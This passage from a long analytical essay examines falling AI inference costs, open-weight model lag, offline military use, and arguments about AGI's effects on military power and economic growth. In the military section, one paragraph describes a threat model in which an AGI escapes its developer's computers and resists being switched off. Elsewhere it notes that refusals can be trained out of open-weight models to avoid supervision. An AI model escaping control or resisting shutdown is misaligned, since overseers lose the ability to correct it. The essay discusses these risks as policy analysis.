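| Epoch AI | a token, cheapest model | to early 2025 | 50 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | a benchmark question, cheapest model | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
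| Gundlach and colleagues | a benchmark run, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | a token, all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

The estimates cover different periods, and prices probably fell fastest early on. Emberson and Roodman also assume a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears, while Zhu's average includes models that nobody looking for a bargain would choose. This difference in buyers doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only 37% to 57% cheaper per token each year. Some newer models may need fewer tokens to reach an old score, which per-token prices don't capture. Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test this.

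Few armies or ministries buy like Emberson and Roodman's hypothetical customer, who switches models to get lower prices. An organisation that keeps using one model gets very little of the saving, because the list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. Companies mostly cut prices by releasing new models, and someone has to test each one before switching to it.

Language models on sale at the same time vary widely in price. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about an organisation's data. At October 2026 list prices, a GPT-6 Astra run cost $8.46 per task, while a run of GLM, a Chinese model, cost $0.055. The comparison doesn't hold quality fixed, but an organisation whose work GLM can handle pays about 150 times less per task than one that needs Astra.

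Even expensive uses of language models may be cheap compared with a salary. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that bills have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that leading models attempt tasks at their 50% time horizon (the length of task they complete half the time) for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. Half of those attempts fail, so each success costs about 6% of what a person would, plus the cost of checking which attempts failed.

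### How much memory a model needs

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model needs enough fast memory to hold the weights:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly publish a model's parameters, or weights, as 16-bit numbers of 2 bytes each, so 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. That is far more than a gaming graphics card holds, but it fits across two data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each.

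Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of values that can be distinguished from 65,536 to 16. A common method divides the weights into small blocks and records a scale for each block. If the scale is 0.1, the computer stores a weight of 0.234 as the whole number 2 and later reads it back as 0.2. Many of these errors cancel out, so a good 4-bit version often performs nearly as well as the original. The loss varies from task to task, though, and tends to get much worse below four bits.

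At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the same 70 billion parameters need 35 GB, plus a few more for the scales. That fits on a 48 GB workstation card, a pair of 24 GB gaming cards, or a laptop with 64 GB of memory that its graphics processor can use. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only about 14 GB and fits on one good gaming card. Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, was running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop in November 2026.

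The largest models are harder to deploy. Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, needs about 525 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Running it takes something like a server with eight 80 GB chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs proper power and cooling.

These figures leave out working memory. A model processing text also stores intermediate results for every token so far. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, uses about a third of a megabyte per token at 16 bits, so a 100,000-token file, about the length of a novel, needs another 33 GB. The laptop that could hold the 4-bit model doesn't have room for this as well. A server with many simultaneous users has the same problem, since each conversation needs its own working memory.

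A low price per token doesn't necessarily mean that a model can run on modest hardware. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This saves money by reducing computation, but all the weights have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that such models offered much of the best value among open-weight models at medium and high cost.

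Chips show a similar split between running costs and upfront costs. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. But each chip has also become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A company with enough work to keep a GB300 busy therefore gets far more performance for its money. A small office that uses one for a few questions a day would leave a very expensive machine mostly idle, while a hosted service can spread the cost of the same chip over thousands of customers.

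### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months.

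A lag of this kind measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, so it doesn't show how long the open model will take to reach today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index in June and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

The gap may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and some hosts may serve degraded versions, which could make the gap look larger than it is. An estimate of four to eight months seems reasonable.

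Models that fit on a single consumer graphics card are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best of them lagged the frontier by a year or less. The gap could have widened or narrowed since then. Small models have improved quickly, but the memory on consumer cards has grown slowly, and the largest models are not limited by it.

Cheap models keep up partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The developer collects the stronger model's answers to many prompts and adjusts the weaker model's weights until it gives similar answers. This costs far less than working out how to produce those answers from scratch.

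Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that Chinese developers were distilling American models, "effectively copying them" and removing their safeguards. According to The Cipher Brief, he put America's lead at six to twelve months. "Copying" is a little strong, since distillation doesn't reveal the original weights and the resulting model is often weaker outside the range of the collected answers. But when a company sells access to its best model, rivals can buy that access and train their own models on the answers.

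### Running a model offline

A downloaded model works without an internet connection, so a ship or military headquarters can keep using it when an enemy jams communications. Questions about upcoming operations stay on site. Downloading the model also removes a dependence on the supplier, which became an issue for the Pentagon in 2026.

All the US armed services were using Anthropic's models when the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. By the May hearing, they had about two months left to stop using them. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses such as battlefield management and weapons development, and that the company had questioned whether its software played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The White House chief of staff then reportedly overruled the designation for the National Security Agency, which signed a revised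 contract with Anthropic. The dispute was unrelated to the models' performance or cost.

An open-weight model can't be withdrawn in a contract dispute, but a Western army might still hesitate to use one from China because nobody knows how to search billions of weights reliably for hidden behaviour. The army could instead have a closed model's developer install a copy inside its own network. This solves the jamming problem, but the developer could still withdraw the model in a contract dispute.

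A local copy gives a small state some independence from both American and Chinese companies. Almost any government can afford a suitable server, which costs roughly as much as one of the Pentagon's new low-cost hypersonic missiles. Michael said those would cost just under half a million dollars each. Finding engineers to maintain the server and adapt the model to the local language may be harder than finding the money.

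For an armed group, the main advantage of running a model on its own computer is that nobody supervises its use. Hosted services can log what users ask, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. A group running an open-weight model on a gaming computer avoids this supervision, and someone with modest skill can train out most of the model's own refusals. The model would be weaker than the best hosted ones, and would have no information about events after its training unless someone supplied it. Whether such a model helps anyone do real harm is a separate question, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

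### What has stayed difficult

Most of an organisation's useful knowledge is in places a new model can't reach, such as old databases, scanned forms and the memories of long-serving staff. Somebody has to connect the systems, decide who may see what, and explain what the data mean. *Same Context, Different Agents* found that adding a "semantic layer", a description of what the data mean, raised the token cost per task by 10% to 90%, depending on the type of model. Having several agents share the work multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4. These figures exclude the time people spend writing and maintaining the descriptions.

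Testing is laborious because a public benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a model will summarise a particular army's maintenance reports. The army needs its own set of reports with known correct summaries, and must repeat the test for each new model and each quantised version. Models also improve so quickly that the one tested may be outdated by the time a thorough six-month evaluation ends.

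Deploying a model on a classified network involves further steps, which cheaper tokens don't shorten. In the United States, an official has to formally authorise a system before it can run on such a network, and takes responsibility for the remaining risk. The hardware has to sit in an approved building, the people who maintain it need security clearances, and updates can't come directly over the internet. Agents are harder to approve than chatbots because they act on other systems, so the official also has to consider everything the agent could reach.

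Reliability is also a problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. In separate tests of professional work such as tax, mortgage processing and legal reasoning, AI models scored between 60% and 90%. These results are mostly for 2025 systems, and newer ones are better, though even Astra scored below half on AutomationBench. Small error rates add up over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time.

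So people have to check the work, and their time quickly becomes the limiting factor. Suppose an analyst who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check an answer. With Astra at $8.46 per task, the total is $18.46. Switching to GLM at $0.055 lowers it to about $10, if GLM's answers are as good. Another 13-fold fall in GLM's price would save only five cents. After that, significant savings can come only from answers that need less checking, or from not checking them. An organisation under pressure, such as in a war, may well choose not to check.

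### Whether cheap models say anything about AGI

The price of a fixed level of ability measures how cheaply companies can repeat something a model has already done, so it can fall for years without any model doing anything new. Doing something new has become more expensive. Training costs for frontier models have risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Gundlach and colleagues also found that progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant, which means that part of the apparent improvement in models came from people spending more on each answer.

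Cheaper deployment would help a laboratory that was already on a path to AGI, but it doesn't show that any laboratory is on one. Better algorithms make existing abilities cheaper to run and also let a laboratory get more out of the same chips when it trains its next model. Modern training has a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforces what works, so cheaper inference also makes training cheaper. Anyone who expects AGI to matter because many copies will run at once, as Amodei does with his millions of instances, also needs each instance to be affordable.

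Price trends may be more useful for predicting what would happen after an AGI was built. If a company sold an AGI at $1,000 per task and the price fell 13-fold each year, the same work would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Open-weight rivals might follow within a year if developers still released their weights and customers had machines large enough to run them. But the past trends come from companies that sold their best models to almost anyone. A company or government that kept an AGI to itself would face no price competition and would give rivals no answers to train their own models on, so its lead could last much longer than four months.

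## Arguments that AGI would change military power

Strategists disagree about what a government could do with a long lead in AGI. Some expect that it could disarm any country, while others expect that it would have a somewhat better army. Military history and existing technology provide evidence on several steps in these arguments.

### Five problems

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, published a list of the security problems AGI might cause. Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee a month later, in testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

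The first problem Mitre describes is the sudden appearance of a decisive weapon. An AGI might find flaws in a rival's software much faster than the rival could repair them, and save up enough of them to attack everything at once. He calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", meaning one that leaves the victim unable to strike back. It depends on surprise, because a rival that saw the attack coming could disconnect its most important systems.

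The second problem is a systemic shift in military power, which wouldn't require any single weapon. If many armies adopted AGI, it would change which qualities win wars, such as the ability to hide or to produce weapons in large numbers. The countries that adapted best would gain power, and they may not be the ones that invented the technology.

The third problem is that AGI could help non-experts build weapons. Mitre describes an AGI that acts as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step of making a cyber weapon or a pathogen. Someone who knows the steps may still be unable to carry them out, but AI agents that did some of them would make it easier. This could make powerful states less safe even if no army became stronger.

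Fourth, an AGI might become an independent actor. It could escape its developer's computers, operate across the internet and resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve its goal while off. Ordinary deterrence might not work on it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that such a system would have different motives from a human enemy and might be impossible to threaten. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

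The fifth problem is instability caused by the race itself. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon might attack first, even if AGI does not exist or the weapon would never have worked.

Evidence against one of these problems may not count against the others. For example, a slow, uneven arrival of AGI would make a sudden decisive weapon less likely, but would do little to stop a frightened government from misjudging its rival. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, accept that the timing and consequences of AGI are uncertain. They plan for it anyway because they think the government would otherwise have no ideas ready if AGI arrived.

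To decide which problem is closest, experts at a January 2026 meeting preferred to watch for systems that can automate large parts of research, work alone for long periods or affect the outcome of a conflict (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Benchmark scores don't help much with this.

### Hiding, command and cyber defence

Mitre gave three examples of contests that a systemic shift could upset: hiding against finding, precision against mass, and centralised against decentralised command. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND study, examines all three, along with cyber attack against cyber defence. It considers AI in general, but its reasoning extends to AGI.

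AI should make military forces easier to find, because it can compare satellite pictures, radar returns and intercepted radio signals much faster than human analysts can. But the side that is hiding can also use AI. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the RAND team's idea of "fog of war machines", software that would run deception continuously by directing decoys, generating fake radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead.

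The RAND team also notes that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. But an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile. Missing data is a firmer limit, because even a superintelligence can't analyse information its sensors never collected. An army with good decoys might therefore stay hidden from a much more intelligent opponent, though probably not from one that also had far more sensors.

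Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) warns against the temptation to use an AGI to direct every platoon from headquarters. It quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". A large headquarters is an easy target, and its orders don't arrive if the enemy jams its communications.

The RAND team expects armies to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it. AI would make both levels more capable, but headquarters and the unit at the front would still each know things the other doesn't. This seems right as long as communications are unreliable. If a commander could see everything that every unit saw, the case for central control would be stronger.

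AI might eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers. Defenders have to protect millions of lines of code in which an attacker needs to find only one flaw, so AI that writes software with far fewer flaws would mostly benefit defenders. In the long run, this could make the decisive cyber strike that Mitre describes less likely. AI may not help defenders much in the first few years, because armed forces keep old software for a long time and attackers could use the same AI to search it for flaws. The AI that guards a network would also become a target.

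### A worked example: quality against numbers

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed a simple model of combat around the start of the First World War. It helps in comparing precision with mass because it shows how much better a weapon has to be to make up for smaller numbers.

Suppose side A has A machines and side B has B machines. Each of A's machines destroys *a* enemies an hour, and each of B's destroys *b*. Side B therefore loses *a*A machines an hour, and side A loses *b*B. As the fight goes on, the quantity *a*A² − *b*B² stays constant, so the side with the larger of the two terms wins. This is Lanchester's square law:

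fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

Strength rises with the square of a force's numbers because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If A has 100 machines that are twice as good as B's, its strength is 2 × 100² = 20,000. B needs only about 141 machines to match it, since 141² is also about 20,000. Doubling quality therefore offsets only a 1.41-fold disadvantage in numbers. With 150 machines, B would win and have 50 left.

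ScienceBlog takes a larger example from the RAND report, in which 300 robot fighters face 950 cheap drones and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. ScienceBlog wrongly says the fighters kill nine aircraft for every one they lose. At that rate, 300 fighters would destroy 2,700 drones, but in the model they destroy about 646, or roughly two each.

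The RAND team took the factor of nine from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51. They think this is probably near the limit of what any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. They also estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. An air force could therefore buy 4.7 robots for the price of one J-20, and each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good as a robot to match them.

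Lanchester's model leaves out most of what decides real battles. It assumes that every machine can reach the fight and shoot at any enemy, with no cover, ammunition shortages, reinforcements or retreat. Cheap drones, for example, may not have the range to reach an island. If forces fire into an area without seeing their targets, their strength is proportional to their numbers rather than to the square of their numbers, so doubling quality makes up for being outnumbered two to one.

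A country that used AGI to run its factories could have more machines as well as better ones. A successful cyber attack would be even more effective, because it would reduce *b*, the rate at which the enemy destroys opposing forces, to zero, and the enemy's numbers would then not matter.

### The decisive-advantage argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the best-known arguments for a decisive advantage in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. It has five main steps:

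1. A laboratory builds an AGI that can do AI research.
2. Many copies of it speed up that research enormously and produce superintelligence.
3. A lead of a few months therefore becomes a very large gap in ability.
4. The leader uses its superintelligence to invent weapons and to build them in automated factories.
5. The new weapons allow it to disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.

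*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and points out that it also assumes the leader can control its own AI. People who accept the first few steps but doubt this assumption tend to expect humanity to go extinct or permanently lose power. A third group expects AI to replace a lot of human work without giving any country such an advantage.

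A numerical example illustrates the third step. Suppose a single number could measure the quality of a country's AI. If that number doubled every year, a country three months ahead would have AI only 19% better than its rival's. If it doubled every month, the leader's AI would be eight times as good as its rival's, even though the lead was still three months.

Research might not speed up that much, because AI research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas. Proponents reply that AI could design better chips, though someone would still have to manufacture them. Keeping the lead would also require keeping the technology secret. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to be able to steal American algorithms, or even a finished AGI's weights, unless laboratories greatly improved their security. A rival with the weights and enough computing power would be months behind at most.

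The best evidence for the fourth step, new weapons, comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. Generous and colleagues compare two ways to search for a method of factorising large numbers that could break some widely used codes. Half a dozen well-paid mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year, for about a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, an AI attempt would be worth making even if it were a million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea.

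That reasoning applies less easily to submarines, which are much more expensive to test. Generous and colleagues note that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. They worry that science will advance faster than such programmes and leave existing weapons vulnerable. But a country with a new design would also have to build it, so slow manufacturing would protect its rivals for a while. Software and small drones are the main exceptions, so it makes sense that both feature heavily in Aschenbrenner's scenarios. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, although they added that another country would probably keep one secret.

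### What the Gulf War showed

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

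In 1996, Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studies combat, drew a different lesson from the same war. American Marines with tanks designed in the 1960s also beat Iraqi armour with very few losses. Many Iraqi crews had piled loose sand around their tanks, which gave little protection and made the tanks easy to see, and had posted no lookouts. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons had been so effective because they were used against badly trained opponents. In computer simulations of one tank battle, at 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis avoided those mistakes.

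Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) extended the argument to the whole twentieth century. Armies that mastered cover, concealment, dispersion and coordinated fire could survive enormous increases in firepower, while other armies suffered badly. New technology therefore tends to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies more than the gap between rich and poor ones. This is a good reason not to assume that every technological lead would produce another Gulf War, but it is a weaker reply to Aschenbrenner's more extreme weapons, since cover would not help much against billions of small drones that could fly around it.

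### Invention and adoption

Mitre supports his point about systemic shifts with Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which argues that adopting a military technology well matters more than inventing it. Horowitz looks at two obstacles to adoption, the financial cost of a new technology and the organisational changes it requires. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but by 1942 the American and Japanese navies had made much better use of it.

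If an AGI's developer sold or released it, copies might be cheap. Horowitz's theory suggests that the remaining obstacle would then be reorganisation, and that the armies least attached to old methods would benefit first. An AGI that one government kept secret would spread more slowly, but that government would still have to reorganise its forces to use it.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity bring the largest gains to countries that spread them through many industries, and that spreading them takes decades and many ordinary engineers. In an earlier paper, Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electricity had improved armed forces gradually and in many different ways, partly by making factories more productive.

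More recent work on AI reaches similar conclusions. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that national advantage depends more on how countries deploy AI than on who develops the best models. The RAND team that studied the four contests thinks the advantage may go to whichever side manages the transition best. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) found deep uncertainty about AI's military effects and concluded that much would depend on how quickly states adapted.

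But AGI could speed up its own adoption. It would already have the kind of skills that people had to learn to use earlier technologies. It could connect old databases, rewrite manuals, train each soldier individually and test thousands of tactics in simulation. A country short of engineers could make up the shortage by running more copies. Ding's evidence comes from technologies that couldn't do any of this, so adopting AGI may take much less time than the decades he describes.

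The reply is persuasive for work that is mostly thinking and writing, but less so for building factories, conducting live trials or persuading a legislature to close a popular base. Officers also have to trust a system before they rely on it in battle, and faster software doesn't necessarily make them trust it sooner. A government could save a lot of time by skipping tests and approvals, so the quickest adopter might also be the most likely to have an accident. AGI would probably shorten adoption from decades to years in some parts of an army and make much less difference in others.

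### Disarming a nuclear power

The last and most demanding step of the decisive-advantage argument is stopping an enemy's missiles. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As evidence that missile defence can work, he cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99%.

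A 99% success rate is excellent against conventional missiles but may not be enough against nuclear ones. If a country had 500 warheads and its attacker destroyed or intercepted 99% of them, five would still get through. The attacker would expect to lose several cities, which is usually enough to deter a government from attacking.

Political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case against a disarming strike in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that such a complicated attack would have to work the first time, because nobody could test it under real conditions. He adds that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and add other ways of delivering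 a warhead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reaches a similar conclusion about drones sent to block missile launchers. The drones would probably miss some launchers, which could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

Generous and colleagues are less confident in existing deterrents, because even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade and AI might find a weakness much sooner. They propose preparing many different ways of retaliating, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could start an arms race.

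Fearon's argument seems the stronger one for large, well-prepared nuclear powers. An AGI might be extremely good at planning an attack and still be unable to guarantee the near-perfect result that disarming them would require. But most countries don't have nuclear weapons, so his argument doesn't apply to them. A state with a large lead in AGI might therefore dominate many countries without being able to disarm the United States, Russia or China.

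### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another acquire a "strategic monopoly" through AI. It would threaten to sabotage the project, by means ranging from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. If every power expected this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

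Several RAND researchers disagree, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr repeats and extends their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Each government would need to know how advanced its rival's AI was. Satellites can count missile silos and photograph data centres, but they can't detect an improved algorithm. Intelligence agencies might learn more, though probably not reliably enough to justify a war.

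Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so there may be no obvious threshold. A government that set its red line too early would have to attack harmless projects, but if it waited too long, the rival might already be able to defend itself.

Escalation is another concern. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack would be easier to carry out but might only cause a delay. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, by outside estimates, and Iran replaced them. Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace during the Cold War because neither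 side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. This is a reasonable defence of studying MAIM, but as a prediction of how governments will behave, it depends on their believing that AI could give one state a decisive advantage. Mazarr finds little sign that they believe this. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model.

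### Riding out a rival's lead

During the Cold War, both superpowers wanted forces that could "ride out" a nuclear attack and still retaliate. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND apply the idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produces. Their aim is to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

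Mazarr proposes a similar policy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". It would disperse and protect data centres, strengthen cyber defences and prepare society to keep working during attacks. The United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI projects. A government that expected to survive its rival's success would have less reason to launch a preventive war.

Many of these measures would be useful even if AGI never arrived, since hospitals and power stations need protection from ordinary hackers too. The strategy's main weakness is that nobody can prepare in detail for weapons that don't exist yet. It should work well against a lead that grows slowly and is visible in small incidents. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, countries may not have time to develop countermeasures, and hardened data centres would not be enough. A country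 also has to stay fairly close to the leader to design good defences, so Mazarr includes continued investment in AI in the strategy.

### Whether to race, and what to talk about

In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have, so she would shorten it. She also hopes AGI could help prevent wars by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

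Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. He points out that leading laboratories' policies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

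Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can observe each other's progress through published tests and computing power use. She also recognises that a state might gain by hiding its progress while others revealed theirs. A fast, secret race would involve both the uncertainty she fears and the haste that worries Brundage.

A RAND report uses game theory to examine the choice between accelerating and holding back, and according to RAND's newsletter, the race could be a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 1 instead of 3.

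Now suppose that rushing is so dangerous that accelerating alone is worth only 2. Each country should then do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is accelerating or holding back. Talks can help in this revised game by giving each side a reason to trust the other, whereas in the original game a promise to hold back is worthless unless somebody can enforce it. Much of the disagreement about negotiating with China is about which game better describes the two countries' situation.

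Aschenbrenner regards a treaty as "fanciful" because either side could break it and race to superintelligence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, are sceptical of traditional arms control because civilian and military AI are often the same product, so inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. That might work for a drone's control system, but it would be much harder to enforce for a general model that can plan both delivery routes and bombing raids.

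After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Chinese officials called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't let either government check what the other is training, which both would need to know before agreeing to slow down.

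## Arguments that AGI would change the economy and politics

Economists disagree about AI even more widely than strategists do. Some calculate that it will add less than 1% to productivity in a decade, while others describe economies that grow by 30% a year. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI won't be able to do and how far that work will hold back everything else. The same question matters in politics, because the main arguments that AGI would weaken democracy assume that governments and companies would no longer need people's work.

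### How to get 0.66%

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, wanted to know how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He used Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 that reduces the problem to one multiplication when the changes are small:

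productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Earlier research suggested that AI could help with about 19.9% of tasks, and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. In early experiments, AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving on their total cost is 14.4%. Saving 14.4% on 4.6% of tasks would lower overall costs by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

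Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is probably too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and harder tasks depend more on context. He expects AI to do little for average wages, though owners of capital would gain relative to workers.

Critics have mostly attacked the inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen a great deal since. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

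*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a projected productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57% to get a productivity increase of about 20% over ten years. This estimate is too high on the paper's own assumptions, because the calculation should use the share of time saved instead of the productivity gain. Someone who gets 175.1% more done in an hour saves about 64% of the time on each task, which lowers the estimate to about 7%. The calculation also leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, and restoring it lowers the estimate to below 2%.

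Much more capable AI would change the result even under the same method. If it affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the formula would give 50% × 50% = 25%. But the formula is an approximation for small changes. A 25% fall in costs lets the same resources produce 1/0.75 times as much, a gain of 33%. If firms could also make more use of the tasks that had become cheaper, the gain might reach 41%.

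The formula's error grows quickly as the savings grow. Suppose AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 99%. The formula gives a gain of 49.5%, whereas standard economic models give anything from a doubling of output to a tenfold increase, depending on how easily the cheap tasks can replace the expensive ones. The formula also leaves out new products and faster science, from which the companies building AGI expect much of the benefit. The 0.66% figure is a reasonable estimate for the chatbots of 2023, but it is not an estimate for AGI.

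### Growth when companies can buy workers

Investment normally has diminishing returns. A workshop gains less from buying each worker a second machine than it did from the first, and it can't produce more workers. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit, because a company could use its profits to add more labour.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explore what would follow. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate, and they find that it doesn't even require new inventions. If an economy saves a fraction *s* of its output and invests in AI workers and other capital, they calculate that growth exceeds 30% when

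cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

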